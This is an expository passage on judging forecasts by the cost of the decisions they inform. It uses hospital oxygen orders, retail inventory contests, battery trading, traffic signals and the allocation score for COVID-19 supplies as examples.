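Average coverage is exactly 80%, so the backtest does not reveal the problem. But because the two forecasts now look identical, an office with 230 cylinders sends 115 to each district. This is the proportional split described earlier, which raises expected unmet need from 8.4 to 9.9 cylinders, with all of the increase in the uncertain district. If each district ordered for itself at the top of the interval, the steady one would buy about 21 more cylinders than it needed for a 90% chance of having enough, and the uncertain one would have only an 80% chance.

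The same thing can happen within a single series. In the November study, a model's 0.1 quantile for hourly air pollution looked sound on average, but when the model forecast a pollution peak, 27% of outcomes fell below that quantile instead of 10%. When another model forecast congestion in Seattle traffic, 29% of actual speeds were above its 0.9 quantile. In both cases, the forecasts were too extreme, and the study found this pattern across many models and datasets. This is a particular problem for anyone who sends help where the forecast is highest, because those forecasts are the most likely to be exaggerated.

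Analysts can correct a model's quantile levels after training. If only 80% of past outcomes fell below the 0.9 quantile, they use a higher quantile from the same model. For one model's 90% intervals on daily Seattle traffic, this raised coverage from 77% to 91%. Across the models in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, a correction fitted to the earliest fifth of the forecasts cut the pooled error on later ones by 37%, but cut the error within groups of similar forecasts by only 15%. One correction moves every forecast in the same direction, so it cannot fix a model that is too high in some cases and too low in others. Fitting the correction to randomly chosen dates instead cut the pooled error by 67%. Planners never have data from the future, so a backtest that mixes dates this way will make a correction look better than it is.

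Checking each district and season separately would find more of these failures, but each check would have less data. With 30 winter weeks, sound 80% intervals could easily cover anywhere from 65% to 95% of outcomes. A manager with so few winters on record can combine her hospital's errors with those of similar hospitals in the same season. This gives her more data but assumes that the hospitals' errors are alike.

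## Simulated decisions on past data

To estimate how many shortages a forecast would have prevented for the oxygen manager, which coverage does not measure, analysts add decisions to a backtest. They fix a decision rule, the costs and the opening stock. For each past week, they use the rule to turn the forecast into an order, then use actual demand to calculate the cost of any units short or left over. They repeat this with another forecast and the same rule, and compare the total costs. Most also include a naive forecast, such as last week's value, and an **oracle**, a forecast that always equals the actual outcome.

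The table shows a replay of the ten weeks of forecasts and demand from the conformal example, comparing the manager's model with one that always forecasts 100. As before, each missing cylinder costs 4 and each unused one costs 1.

| Forecast | Order | Total short | Total left over | Cost over ten weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager's model | The forecast | 129 | 51 | 567 |
| Always 100 | The forecast | 120 | 28 | 508 |
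| Manager's model | Forecast plus 17 | 45 | 137 | 317 |
| Always 100 | Forecast plus 17 | 47 | 125 | 313 |

The constant forecast is more accurate, with an average error of 14.8 cylinders against 18 for the model. But once the manager adds a buffer, using either forecast costs almost the same, and the buffer alone cuts the cost of using the model by 44%. Ten weeks are too few to rank two forecasters, though much larger replays have found the same pattern.

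For a single order with no carry-over, a replay adds nothing to the quantile score, because the score is already proportional to the manager's cost. Replays are useful when deliveries take weeks, stock carries over or the available actions are limited.

### Shops and spare parts

Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2019), in *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, simulated inventory decisions on the monthly industry series from the M3 competition. They used an **order-up-to policy**, in which the planner regularly tops up the stock on hand and on order to a target level, and varied the lead time (the wait between order and delivery). Methods that combine several forecasts led to the best inventory performance. The last-value rule did poorly, and so did the Holt and Holt-Winters methods, which extend recent trends. The trend methods probably did poorly partly because they leave the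 planner with too much stock when an upward trend stops during the lead time.

Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, ran a similar test on the Walmart sales from the M5 competition. They used quantile forecasts and counted the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost at least as much as losing sales. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was sometimes not the best for the shop, especially for products that rarely sell and for short lead times and review periods.

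One reason may be the asymmetry described earlier, that when shortages cost more than surpluses, ordering below the best quantity costs more than ordering above it by the same amount. Suppose each missing cylinder costs 19 instead of 4, so that the best order is the 0.95 quantile, or 133. A forecaster whose 0.95 quantile is 12 too low costs the hospital about 51 a week, while one whose quantile is 15 too high costs it about 49, despite being less accurate.

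Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Forecasting Models by Multi-Echelon Inventory Cost*, show the same effect on daily sales from one Walmart food department in California. They ran seven forecasting methods through a one-day ordering problem in which a shortage costs 5 and a surplus costs 1. These are four of the seven:

| Method | Average absolute error | Average daily cost | Share of demand met |
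| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last value | 1.505 | 4.52 | 53% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.293 | 3.85 | 61% |
| LSTM (a neural network that reads the series in order) | 1.243 | 3.70 | 62% |
| Temporal CNN (a neural network that scans for patterns over time) | 1.293 | 3.67 | 63% |

The trees and the temporal CNN have the same average error, but decisions based on the CNN cost 5% less because it forecasts too high more often. When a shortage costs only 2, the LSTM is the cheapest method.

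The researchers ordered the point forecast with no safety buffer, although the target quantile level with these costs is 0.833. Even the best method left more than a third of demand unmet. Their results therefore rank the methods under an ordering rule that few shops would choose. They also describe a version in which a distribution centre supplies several stores, and conclude that forecast errors at the centre do disproportionate damage, but they give no cost figures for it.

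For spare parts, *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) reports a sharper reversal. The machine-learning methods XGBoost and random forests had the best accuracy scores, but Croston's method and two methods derived from it could lead to substantially lower costs. This can happen because, for a part that sells one week in four, the forecast with the lowest average absolute error is zero every week, and a planner who follows it never has the part in stock. The simulation used synthetic demand, so the result depends on how the researchers generated the demand data.

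A planner with limited time may gain more by improving the stock policy than the forecast. Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023), in *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, found that more accurate forecasts generally reduced inventory costs on the M5 data, but that optimising the stock policy could save more.

### The VN2 contest

The VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge, which Szabłowski won, scored entrants on the cost of their orders instead of the accuracy of their forecasts. It covered the 599 store-product pairs described earlier, from 67 grocery stores. Entrants ordered once a week for six weeks, and each delivery took two full weeks, so an order placed at the end of week 0 went on sale in week 3. Each unit of unmet demand was a lost sale and cost 1.0. Each unit left at the end of a week cost 0.2 and carried over without spoiling. All entrants began with the same stock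 and faced the same demand, and costs were counted for two more weeks to include the last delivery.

These costs give a target quantile level of 1.0/(1.0 + 0.2), or 0.833. A simple rule turned Szabłowski's point forecasts for the next three weeks into orders:

1. Project the stock at the start of week 3 by adding the deliveries already on their way and subtracting the forecast sales for weeks 1 and 2.
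2. Set a target for week 3 equal to the forecast F plus a buffer of 0.967 × φ × √F.
3. Order the difference, or nothing if the projected stock already exceeds the target.

Here 0.967 is the safety-stock multiplier for the 0.833 level, and the factor φ turns √F into a rough standard deviation. Szabłowski chose the φ that gave the lowest total cost on a past validation period and used the same value for every product.

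For example, suppose a shop has 14 units, expects deliveries of 9 in week 1 and 8 in week 2, and forecasts sales of 10, 12 and 16 for weeks 1 to 3. The projected stock is 14 + 9 − 10 = 13 after week 1 and 13 + 8 − 12 = 9 after week 2. If φ is 1, the target for week 3 is 16 + 0.967 × 4, or about 20, so the shop orders 20 − 9 = 11.

Szabłowski's total cost was 3,763 euros, 13.2% less than the 4,334 euros of the organisers' benchmark. The benchmark combined a 13-week moving average, adjusted for the season, with a rule that kept four weeks of forecast sales in stock or on order. An order has to cover three weeks, so the benchmark in effect held one week of average sales as a buffer for every product. A product that sells 80 times as much as another therefore got a buffer 80 times as large, whereas the square-root rule would make it only about nine times as large.

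The 13.2% thus combines the gains from a better forecast and a better rule, and Szabłowski does not separate them. Running the benchmark's moving average through the winning rule would show how much each contributed.

The result shows that an entrant can win without a full predictive distribution when each decision needs only one quantile and past data are available to tune the buffer. The rule still accounts for uncertainty, because the buffer is an estimate of it. Szabłowski does not compare the rule with one that uses forecast quantiles, so we don't know whether a full distribution would have helped. He lists quantiles from a predictive distribution as the first extension to try.

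A better account of uncertainty might fix two weaknesses in the rule. It gives the same buffer to any two products with the same forecast, even if sales of one are much more erratic. If the shop had to divide a fixed supply between them, it would make the same mistake as the health office that treated the steady and uncertain districts alike. The rule also treats sales in weeks 1 and 2 as known when it projects the stock, so φ has to make up for forecast errors in those weeks too. Sampled sales paths for all three weeks would include those errors directly.

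### Batteries, traffic lights and frost

The owner of a grid battery earns money by charging when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive, so the order of the prices can matter more than their level. In the following example, there are four quarter-hours, and the owner can buy once and then sell once.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average error | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
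| Actual price | 40 | 60 | 90 | 50 | | |
| Forecast A | 70 | 90 | 120 | 80 | 30 | Buys at 40, sells at 90 |
| Forecast B | 65 | 55 | 60 | 70 | 20 | Buys at 60, sells at 50 |

Forecast B has the smaller error, but its user loses 10 while the user of forecast A gains 50.

Falezza (2026), in *When Forecast Accuracy Fails*, measures how well a forecast ranks prices using Kendall's τ, the share of price pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In 24,000 simulated trading runs, Falezza gave a battery's trading algorithm artificial forecasts with different values of τ. Revenue rose steeply until τ reached about 0.7, and when τ was above roughly 0.85 to 0.95, the battery earned at least 97% of what it would have earned with perfect foresight.

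The results for real forecasts on German prices from 2023 to 2025 support a narrower conclusion:

| Forecast | Average error (euros per MWh) | Kendall's τ | Share of perfect-foresight revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning, blended with day-ahead prices | 1.30 | 0.948 | 99.7% |
| Day-ahead prices | 2.22 | 0.928 | 99.5% |
| Machine learning alone | 2.75 | 0.918 | 99.2% |
| Yesterday's prices | 30.1 | 0.000 | 32.8% |

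Average error and τ rank these forecasts in the same order, so the comparison cannot show which measure predicts revenue better. The artificial forecasts cannot show this either, because Falezza made them by adding noise to the true prices, which raises the error and scrambles the order of the prices at the same time. The table does show that, after a point, more accuracy adds little revenue. Cutting the error from 2.75 to 1.30 raised revenue by half a percentage point, which Falezza values at under 9 euros a day for a battery that earns about 1,750 euros a day.

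The choice of market had a larger effect. A version of the system that sold only reserve capacity to grid operators earned 1,131 euros a day, compared with 1,696 euros for a version that also traded energy. The system makes that choice in a weekly plan, before it uses any intraday price forecast.

Long, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Traffic Forecasts Fail to Improve Signal Control*, found a case where even an oracle did not help. They simulated nine junctions in Xuancheng, China, with demand reconstructed from traffic records, and kept seven days for the final test. Their forecasts had about 4% less error than historical averages. Every 30 seconds, a controller chose the green lights by simulating the next minute of traffic. They compared three versions of the controller that differed only in their assumptions about arriving cars.

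| Assumption about arrivals | Total queueing (vehicle-seconds) | Change | 95% range of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new cars | 851,022 | | |
| Forecast arrivals | 902,821 | 6.1% more | 1.2% less to 12.9% more |
| Actual future departures (oracle) | 879,866 | 3.4% more | 3.1% less to 7.2% more |

The test shows no reliable benefit from forecasts, even with perfect information about when cars would set off. It also does not show that forecasts made queues worse, since both ranges include zero and the test covered only seven days.

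Long and colleagues traced part of the problem to the junctions. Seven of the nine had only one effective setting for their lights, so no forecast could change what the controller did there. The controller's model of how cars move through the junctions also differed slightly from the simulator that tested it, and optimising against a flawed model can lead to worse choices even when the inputs are better. In an artificial junction with a known burst of traffic on the way, the controller did benefit from future information, which cut the quantity it was minimising by 61.5%.

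The decision rule again had a larger effect than the forecast. A simple rule called MaxPressure, which compares the queues before and after each junction, reduced queueing by 20% relative to lights on a fixed timetable, without using any forecast. Before paying for a better forecast, an organisation could test its decision rule with a perfect one (an oracle) to see whether better forecasts would improve its decisions.

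The best forecast can also depend on the user. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared two sets of European weather forecasts for 2021, one from the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and one from a machine-learning model called ArchesWeatherGen. The two scored about equally well on standard measures for temperature 15 days ahead. The researchers then simulated growers who cover their plants whenever the forecast implies that covering them is cheaper on average.

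Growers who used the machine-learning model had costs up to 15% lower for hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, but up to 11% higher for sensitive plants, which die in mild cold. In a similar test with heat warnings, the machine-learning model also did better at high temperature thresholds, by up to 9% ten days ahead. In a third test, on how much wind power to promise in advance, the two models differed little. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this is because a wind-power seller uses the whole range of the forecast, as the standard scores do, whereas a grower cares mainly about temperatures near one threshold.

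The researchers checked each model against a different reconstruction of the actual weather, which may explain some of the gap between the models.

*Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) explains why rankings can switch like this. A forecaster who issued the true probabilities would rank first in every task. But imperfect forecasters are wrong in different places, and each task penalises errors in some places more than others.

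Forecasts also cost money, and a simulation can include that cost. *Forecast Workflow Bench* (Nagashima, 2026) gave language models a budget for forecasts and asked them to set capacity in 1,251 simulated electricity and cycle-hire cases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra bought a few cheap short-range forecasts, spent 2.5% of the budget and did better than fixed purchasing policies under all three weightings of losses against forecast costs.

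### Training a model on the cost of its decisions

If forecast error is a poor guide to cost, analysts can use **decision-focused learning**, which fits a model to minimise the cost of the action chosen from its forecasts. The usual approach, **predict-then-optimise**, fits a model to minimise forecast error and then uses its output to choose an action.

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, set out a loss for this purpose, which applies when the cost of a plan adds up from unknown quantities such as travel times:

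decision loss = cost of the plan chosen from the forecast − cost of the best plan in hindsight

Suppose a hospital van can take either of two routes, and route A will actually take 30 minutes and route B 35.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Average error | Route chosen | Decision loss | SPO+ loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 50 | 15 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 34 | 1.5 | A | 0 | 1 |
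| 33 | 32 | 3 | B | 5 | 7 |

The forecast with errors of 3 minutes leads the van to take the slower route, while the one with errors of 15 minutes does no harm. *PolyStepOR* (2026), a paper on training methods, notes more generally that small errors near a decision boundary can make the resulting decision much worse.

The decision loss is hard to train on directly. Most training methods adjust a model in small steps, following the slope of the loss. If the forecast for route B stays at 50 minutes while the forecast for A rises from 45, the decision loss stays at 0 until the forecast for A passes 50, then jumps to 5. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the model.

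Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a substitute called SPO+, which is never smaller than the decision loss and slopes towards better forecasts. With two routes, and A the faster, it is

the larger of 0 and (actual gap − 2 × forecast gap)

where each gap is the time for B minus the time for A. The actual gap here is 5 minutes, so the loss reaches zero once the forecast gap is at least 2.5 in the right direction. A model trained this way learns to get the difference between the routes right, but not necessarily the travel times.

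An analyst doesn't need these methods for the oxygen order, because quantile regression at the 0.8 level already trains the model on the cost of the order.

*End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) notes that when the cost is a simple sum of the unknown quantities, as travel time is, only their averages matter. Ordinary training then leads to the best decisions if the model can learn the true averages, so decision-focused learning should help mainly when the model is too simple to do so. Suppose travel times rise along a curve as rain increases, but the model can only fit straight lines. Ordinary training finds the lines that fit best overall, while decision-focused learning finds lines that cross at the right amount of rain, which is all the driver needs to choose the faster route.

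The same reasoning applies to collecting data. Liu's tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) argues that analysts shouldn't gather data simply where forecasts are most uncertain. If route B is always much slower, its exact travel time doesn't affect the driver's choice, however uncertain it is.

Training on decisions has drawbacks too. The computer may have to solve the planning problem again for every example at every step of training. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) reduces this work by reusing the value that a solver assigns to loosening each constraint slightly, like the value of one more cylinder in the fixed-supply problem. A model trained for one set of costs may also serve other users badly. Shahroudi and colleagues note that a weather service, for example, cannot foresee everything its forecasts will be used for.

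In *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found small gains in a direct comparison on retail data. They combined four probabilistic forecasts for each of 28,903 Walmart series. They used 56 days of data to choose the weights in three ways, aiming for the best forecast score, the lowest inventory cost or a balance of both. They then measured the inventory cost over the next 28 days, with a holding cost of 1 per unit.

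| Cost of a unit short | Weights chosen for forecast score | Weights chosen for cost | Weights chosen for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 65.4 |
| 9 | 93.9 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| 19 | 124.9 | 121.6 | 122.3 |

Choosing the weights to minimize cost saved 0.5%, 1.7% and 2.6%. The saving probably grows with the shortage cost because the order then depends on a high quantile, while the forecast score covers the whole distribution. These weights also made the forecast score 3% worse in the first case and about 50% worse in the last. Balancing the two goals kept most of the saving in the second and third cases and gave better forecast scores than either other choice. At the lowest shortage cost, one of the four original forecasts, based on the Poisson distribution, gave a cost of 64.6, lower than any combination.

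Wang and colleagues left out 1,587 series that had sold nothing in the 56 days and then sold again, reasoning that past sales could not have predicted the later sales. A real shop would still have had to decide whether to stock those products.

### What a replay leaves out

Every total in these studies depends on assumed costs. The VN2 organisers set theirs at 1.0 and 0.2, and Szabłowski says that real shops rarely observe such costs directly. Raeth and Ludwig searched for published cost functions for weather decisions, found none, and wrote their own.

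The assumed cost of a missing cylinder can change which forecast ranks first. In the ten-week oxygen replay with a buffer of 17, the constant forecast is cheaper if a missing cylinder costs less than 6, and the manager's model is cheaper above that. The finance office put the cost at 2 and would prefer the constant forecast, while the doctors put it at 9 and would prefer the model. Analysts can repeat the replay over a range of costs, as Raeth and Ludwig did, and report where the ranking changes.

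The demand in a replay may also differ from what people wanted. Long and colleagues had to fill in missing parts of some car journeys, and their oracle had the times when cars set off but not when they reached the junctions. Retail replays usually treat recorded sales as demand. If a shop ran out of stock, its records omit the customers who left without buying, so the replay doesn't penalise a forecast for failing to serve them. This favours forecasts that are too low.

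A replay also assumes that the planner's decisions would not have changed history. A shop that often runs out of stock may lose customers permanently, and a large battery can move the prices it trades at. The test periods also tend to be short. VN2 had six rounds of orders, and the Walmart studies by Marik's and Wang's groups each tested a single 28-day period, so one unusual month could change the ranking.

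The simulated planner in these replays always follows the rule, whereas a real manager may distrust the forecast, add ten cylinders after a phone call from the ward or forget to place an order. Such departures could cancel the advantage of a better forecast or make up for a bad one. A hospital that records both the orders its system calculates and the orders its staff place can replay both to estimate how much the staff's changes cost or saved.

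## Hospital supplies in the Omicron wave

Replays can also test how well forecasts help planners divide a fixed supply. Gerding and colleagues ran one for the winter of 2021 to 2022, when the Omicron variant of COVID-19 filled American hospitals. They took the forecasts of hospital admissions that teams had issued at the time and worked out how a planner following each one would have divided a hypothetical limited stock among the states. They then used actual admissions to calculate how much need would have gone unmet.

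### The allocation score

Their measure, the **allocation score**, takes three steps.

1. Choose a loss. Each unit of unmet need counts as one, wherever it occurs, and leftover units cost nothing.
2. Find the split that would minimise the expected loss if the forecast were right. This is the equal-quantile split, which gives every place the same quantile of its own forecast.
3. When the needs are known, add up the unmet need under that split. Then subtract the amount that an oracle, knowing every need in advance, would have left unmet with the same supply.

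The result is the unmet need that a better split would have avoided, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

In the earlier example of two places with exponential forecasts of scale 1 and 4, the best split of 10 units is 2 and 8. Suppose the needs turn out to be 1 and 10. The second place is then 2 units short. Total need is 11, so even a perfect forecast would leave 1 unit unmet, and the score is 2 − 1 = 1. The score is above zero because the forecast put the second place's need at four times the first's, when it was ten times as large.

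The score always equals the total units left over or the total units short, whichever is smaller, because an oracle could have moved leftover units to places that were short until either the leftovers or the shortages ran out. The table repeats the example with other supplies.

| Supply | Split | Units left over | Units short | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 and 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 and 6.4 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
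| 10 | 2 and 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 2.2 and 8.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 2.4 and 9.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 13 | 2.6 and 10.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The score peaks when supply equals total need. With 5 units, both places use everything they get, so moving units between them would not help. With 13 units, both have enough. In between, one place can hold spare units while the other runs short.

### The ensemble and the population split

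The forecasts came from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each Monday, teams submitted 23 quantiles of daily new hospital admissions for each state. Gerding and colleagues used the 14-day-ahead forecasts made on the 15 Mondays from 22 November 2021 to 28 February 2022, and only from models that covered all 50 states and Washington DC. They assumed that each new admission needed one unit of some supply and that the country had 15,000 units, too few at the peak of the wave but more than enough before and after it.

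The comparison also included two benchmarks that resemble what officials often do without a model. The hub's baseline forecast repeats the latest observed admissions, and a population split gives each state a share proportional to its population.

Nine models submitted forecasts in each of 13 weeks. The table gives their average scores and, for comparison, the weighted interval score, which is the hub's usual measure of forecast quality. Lower scores are better on both measures.

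| Method | Allocation score | Weighted interval score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVIDhub-ensemble (combines the eligible models) | 389 | 70 |
| Population split | 464 | |
| COVIDhub-trained_ensemble | 483 | 87 |
| CU-select | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns (another team's ensemble) | 526 | 67 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 594 | 93 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 643 | 112 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 707 | 116 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 929 | 110 |
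| USC-SI_kJalpha | 1,473 | 155 |

Of the three ensembles, only the main one did better than dividing supplies by population. Following any individual team's model would have been worse than the population split.

The ensemble's lead is 16% of the avoidable shortfall, but only 75 units, or half a percent of the supply. Gerding and colleagues point out that a difference in scores can be small compared with the total supply, or with the accuracy with which officials can carry out a plan. They give no margin of error for the 75 units. The population split did better than the ensemble for 3 January 2022, near the national peak, scoring 865 to 873.

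Dividing supplies by population is right when every state has the same number of admissions per resident. Admission rates were probably more even across states during Omicron, which reached most of the country within a few weeks, than they would be in an outbreak concentrated in one region. In a regional outbreak, a population split would send much of the stock to states with few patients. I expect forecasts would beat it by more in that case, but thirteen weeks of data from one wave are not enough to confirm this.

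The two measures give similar rankings. The same four models lead on both, and the rank correlation across the nine is 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). But the model with the best weighted interval score, JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, came fourth among the models on allocation. Its weekly rank was consistently high on the interval score but varied widely on allocation.

### How a biased forecast can divide supplies well

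The disagreement is clearest in the forecasts for 3 January, which teams made by 20 December. Hospitals admitted 19,581 people that day, so even an oracle with 15,000 units would have left about 4,600 needs unmet. These are three of the ten models that forecast that date:

| Model | Avoidable unmet need | Weighted interval score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CU-select | 669 | 133 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 |
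| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 |

CU-select had the best allocation score of the ten, although its forecasts were too low, which worsened its interval score. JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best interval score but the third-worst allocation score. In many states, its distributions were closer to actual admissions than CU-select's, and its wider intervals contained them more often. But allocations based on its forecasts would have sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan, and the surplus would have reduced unmet need if sent to Florida and California instead. CU-select made some similar errors, most visibly in Ohio, but it estimated the states' relative needs more accurately.

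For example, two districts will need 150 and 50 cylinders, and the health office has 160 to divide. In both forecasts below, each district's uncertainty is proportional to its mean, so the best split is proportional to the means.

| Forecast | Average error | Split of 160 | Units short | Allocation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 and 25 | 50 | 120 and 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 120 and 80 | 30 | 96 and 64 | 54 | 14 |

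The forecast that halves both districts' needs has the larger error, but it leads to a perfect split because it keeps the ratio of three to one. The other forecast has a smaller error, but it is too low for one district and too high for the other, so 14 cylinders sit unused in the wrong district.

The weighted interval score does not account for the tradeoff between states, because analysts score each state separately and then average the scores. Changing the forecast for Ohio changes only Ohio's interval score, but when supply is fixed, a larger share for Ohio leaves less for the other states.

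Bias in the forecasts is harmless only if it is about the same proportion everywhere and the forecasts are used to divide the stock, not to decide how much to buy.

The peak from the two-place example also appears in the admissions data. When Gerding and colleagues rescored the 3 January forecasts with supplies from 200 to 60,000 units, scores were highest just under 20,000, close to actual admissions. Over the season, scores were generally highest around the last Monday of December, when admissions rose past 15,000, and the last Monday of January, when they fell back below it. In early December and late February, the average score across models was below 100. The 13-week averages therefore mainly reflect the smaller number of weeks in between.

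### Limits of the study

The supply of 15,000 units does not represent a real product. Only some admitted patients need a ventilator, and they may use it for days, so the number in use depends on earlier admissions as well as today's. Gerding and colleagues acknowledge that their link between admissions and need is too simple, and suggest modeling how many patients need the item. The score also treats each date as a separate problem, whereas in a real shortage a ventilator left over in Ohio one week would still be there the next.

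The score counts every unmet unit equally, regardless of state, and does not account for fairness. The researchers suggest that a shortage of the same size could do more harm in places with more vulnerable residents, but they did not test this. Weighting shortages differently by state might change the models' ranking.

The calculation needs a full distribution for each state, but the hub had collected only 23 quantiles. The researchers drew a smooth curve through the quantiles and attached normal tails below the 0.01 quantile and above the 0.99 quantile. They report that the resulting errors seem fairly minor between those two levels but could be severe in the tails if, for example, a team's true distribution was strongly skewed.

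When supply is far from the forecast total, the common quantile moves to an extreme level, so the tails of the forecasts matter. This may help explain why, for 3 January, USC-SI_kJalpha ranked third of the ten models with 15,000 units but seventh when the researchers averaged its score evenly over supplies from 200 to 60,000. They describe the rankings as fairly stable across supplies, which fits CU-select, ranked first on both measures, better than it fits USC-SI_kJalpha.

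The reconstruction also weakens the incentive for honesty. The allocation score is proper when the analyst has the forecaster's real distribution, but when the analyst rebuilds it afterwards, a team could expect a better score by reporting quantiles it did not believe. The teams could not have exploited this, since the score did not exist when they submitted. A hub that wanted to use the score could announce the scoring method in advance, or ask teams to submit their proposed splits for a few stated supply levels. With the second option, teams would have more numbers to report, but nobody would have to guess at the tails of their distributions.

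The study's main limitation is that its simulated office differs from a real one. Real officials weigh forecasts alongside phone calls, local knowledge and political constraints, so the study cannot show whether a forecast would have improved on the split of supplies they would have chosen without it. Gerding and colleagues propose comparing forecast-based splits with ones that experts draw up without forecasts, and running pilots in real time.

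### Later work

Gerding and colleagues downloaded the admissions data again between the March 2024 preprint and the final journal version, and the averages stayed the same, which is a small check on the result.

Forecast hubs do not appear to have adopted the allocation score. According to its June 2026 manual (Krystalli, Reich and colleagues), the *hubEvals* software for scoring hub forecasts does not offer it for quantile forecasts, although two of the software's developers, Reich and Ray, also worked on the score. The software instead offers the weighted interval score and its components, along with bias, the error of the median and interval coverage. Recent evaluations also use the interval score. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026) applies a version of it to US hospital admissions for flu, and *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care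 syndromic indicators* (2026) uses it for the European hub. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls it the field's "de facto standard".

Other researchers have responded with scores for different decisions. Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, agree that the allocation score describes the shortages of the pandemic. But they argue that in an ordinary year officials must decide in autumn whether to prepare for a severe flu season, for instance with a vaccination campaign, and that the cost-loss rule fits this decision.

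Gerlee and colleagues compare the cost of following a model with the cost of following the historical frequency of severe seasons. If preparing costs 30% of the loss it would avoid, it is worthwhile when the chance of a severe season exceeds 30%. Based on past seasons, that chance is 32%, so an official who relies on history prepares in all seven seasons of their test. An official who follows the model CU-BMA prepares in two, including the only severe one, and an official with perfect foresight prepares in one. The model avoids five of the six unnecessary campaigns, for a value score of 5/6, or 0.83. If preparing costs 60% of the loss, neither the model nor the historical frequency ever justifies it, so the model's value score is zero.

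Only two of the seven listed models had a positive value when averaged over cost ratios from 0.05 to 0.95, and one of them was a historical baseline. These rankings are fragile because the data include only one severe season. The mathematical result is more reliable. For normal distributions, forecasts that are too high and too low by the same amount get the same expected interval score but can lead to very different costs for an official deciding whether to prepare. A uniform bias that does no harm when an office divides a fixed stock can therefore be harmful in this decision.

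Bilinski (2025), in *Sunny with a Chance of Hurricane*, lists the allocation score among recent innovations but examines the more basic question of whether hub forecasts correctly signalled that COVID-19 cases or hospital admissions would rise, fall or turn. Ensemble forecasts did best, but a given signal was right only about 60% to 80% of the time. *From metric to action*, which estimates the value of forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases to different decision makers, also found that ensembles were often, but not always, the most valuable.

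## Choosing which people or places get help

A health office can split cylinders between districts in any proportion, but a housing agency with 100 places and 1,000 applicants has to choose whom to help. Job centres, schools and charities face the same problem. Many of them predict each person's need, rank people by the prediction, and help them in that order until the money runs out.

### Why the highest forecasts are usually too high

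Suppose applicants' true need averages 50 on some scale, with a standard deviation of 10. The agency's forecast for each applicant is the true need plus a random error that averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 10. On average, the forecasts are right across all applicants but too high for those with the highest forecasts.

A forecast of 80 could come from someone with a need of 80 and no error, or from someone with a need of 65 and an error of 15. The latter is about nine times as likely, because very few people have a need of 80. If need and errors both follow bell curves, the expected need of an applicant with a forecast of 80 is

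50 + [10² / (10² + 10²)] × (80 − 50) = 65

The fraction in square brackets is the share of the variation in forecasts that comes from real differences in need. Here it is one half, so the agency should move each forecast halfway toward the average, an adjustment statisticians call **shrinkage**.

If the agency helps the 100 applicants with the highest forecasts, their forecasts will average about 75 and their true need about 62. The forecasts are still useful, since a lottery would select people with an average need of 50, and an agency that knew everyone's true need could select people with an average of 68. But an official who trusted the forecasts would think that using them beat a lottery by 25 points, when the real gain is about 12.

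Decision analysts call this effect the **optimizer's curse**, a term from a 2006 paper on choosing between investments. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives revised results for a simulated choice among three options. If the options are equally good, the chosen one on average falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. If each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the average shortfall is 0.54, more than twice the figure in the original paper. In that case, the planner picks the best option 73% of the time. The shortfall grows with the number of options, reaching about two standard deviations with 30 equally good ones, according to a textbook passage quoted in the essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

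Models trained on past outcomes already do some of this shrinking, so an agency should not automatically halve its software's forecasts. To see whether they need more shrinking, it can group past applicants by forecast and compare each group's average forecast with its average outcome. The models that exaggerated pollution peaks in the calibration tests would fail this kind of check.

### When shrinking changes the order

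If every forecast is equally uncertain, shrinking lowers the high forecasts but leaves the ranking alone. The ranking can change when the agency knows more about some applicants than others:

| Applicant | Forecast | Standard deviation of the error | Expected need | Chance that need exceeds 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (short record) | 80 | 10 | 65 | 1.7% |
| B (long record) | 75 | 5 | 70 | 1.3% |

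B has the lower forecast but the higher expected need, because B's forecast contains less error. If help does more good for people in greater need, B should come first. If the programme aims to reach people whose need exceeds 80, A should come first, because A's need is more uncertain and so more likely to be that high. An agency therefore has to decide on its goal before it can rank people correctly.

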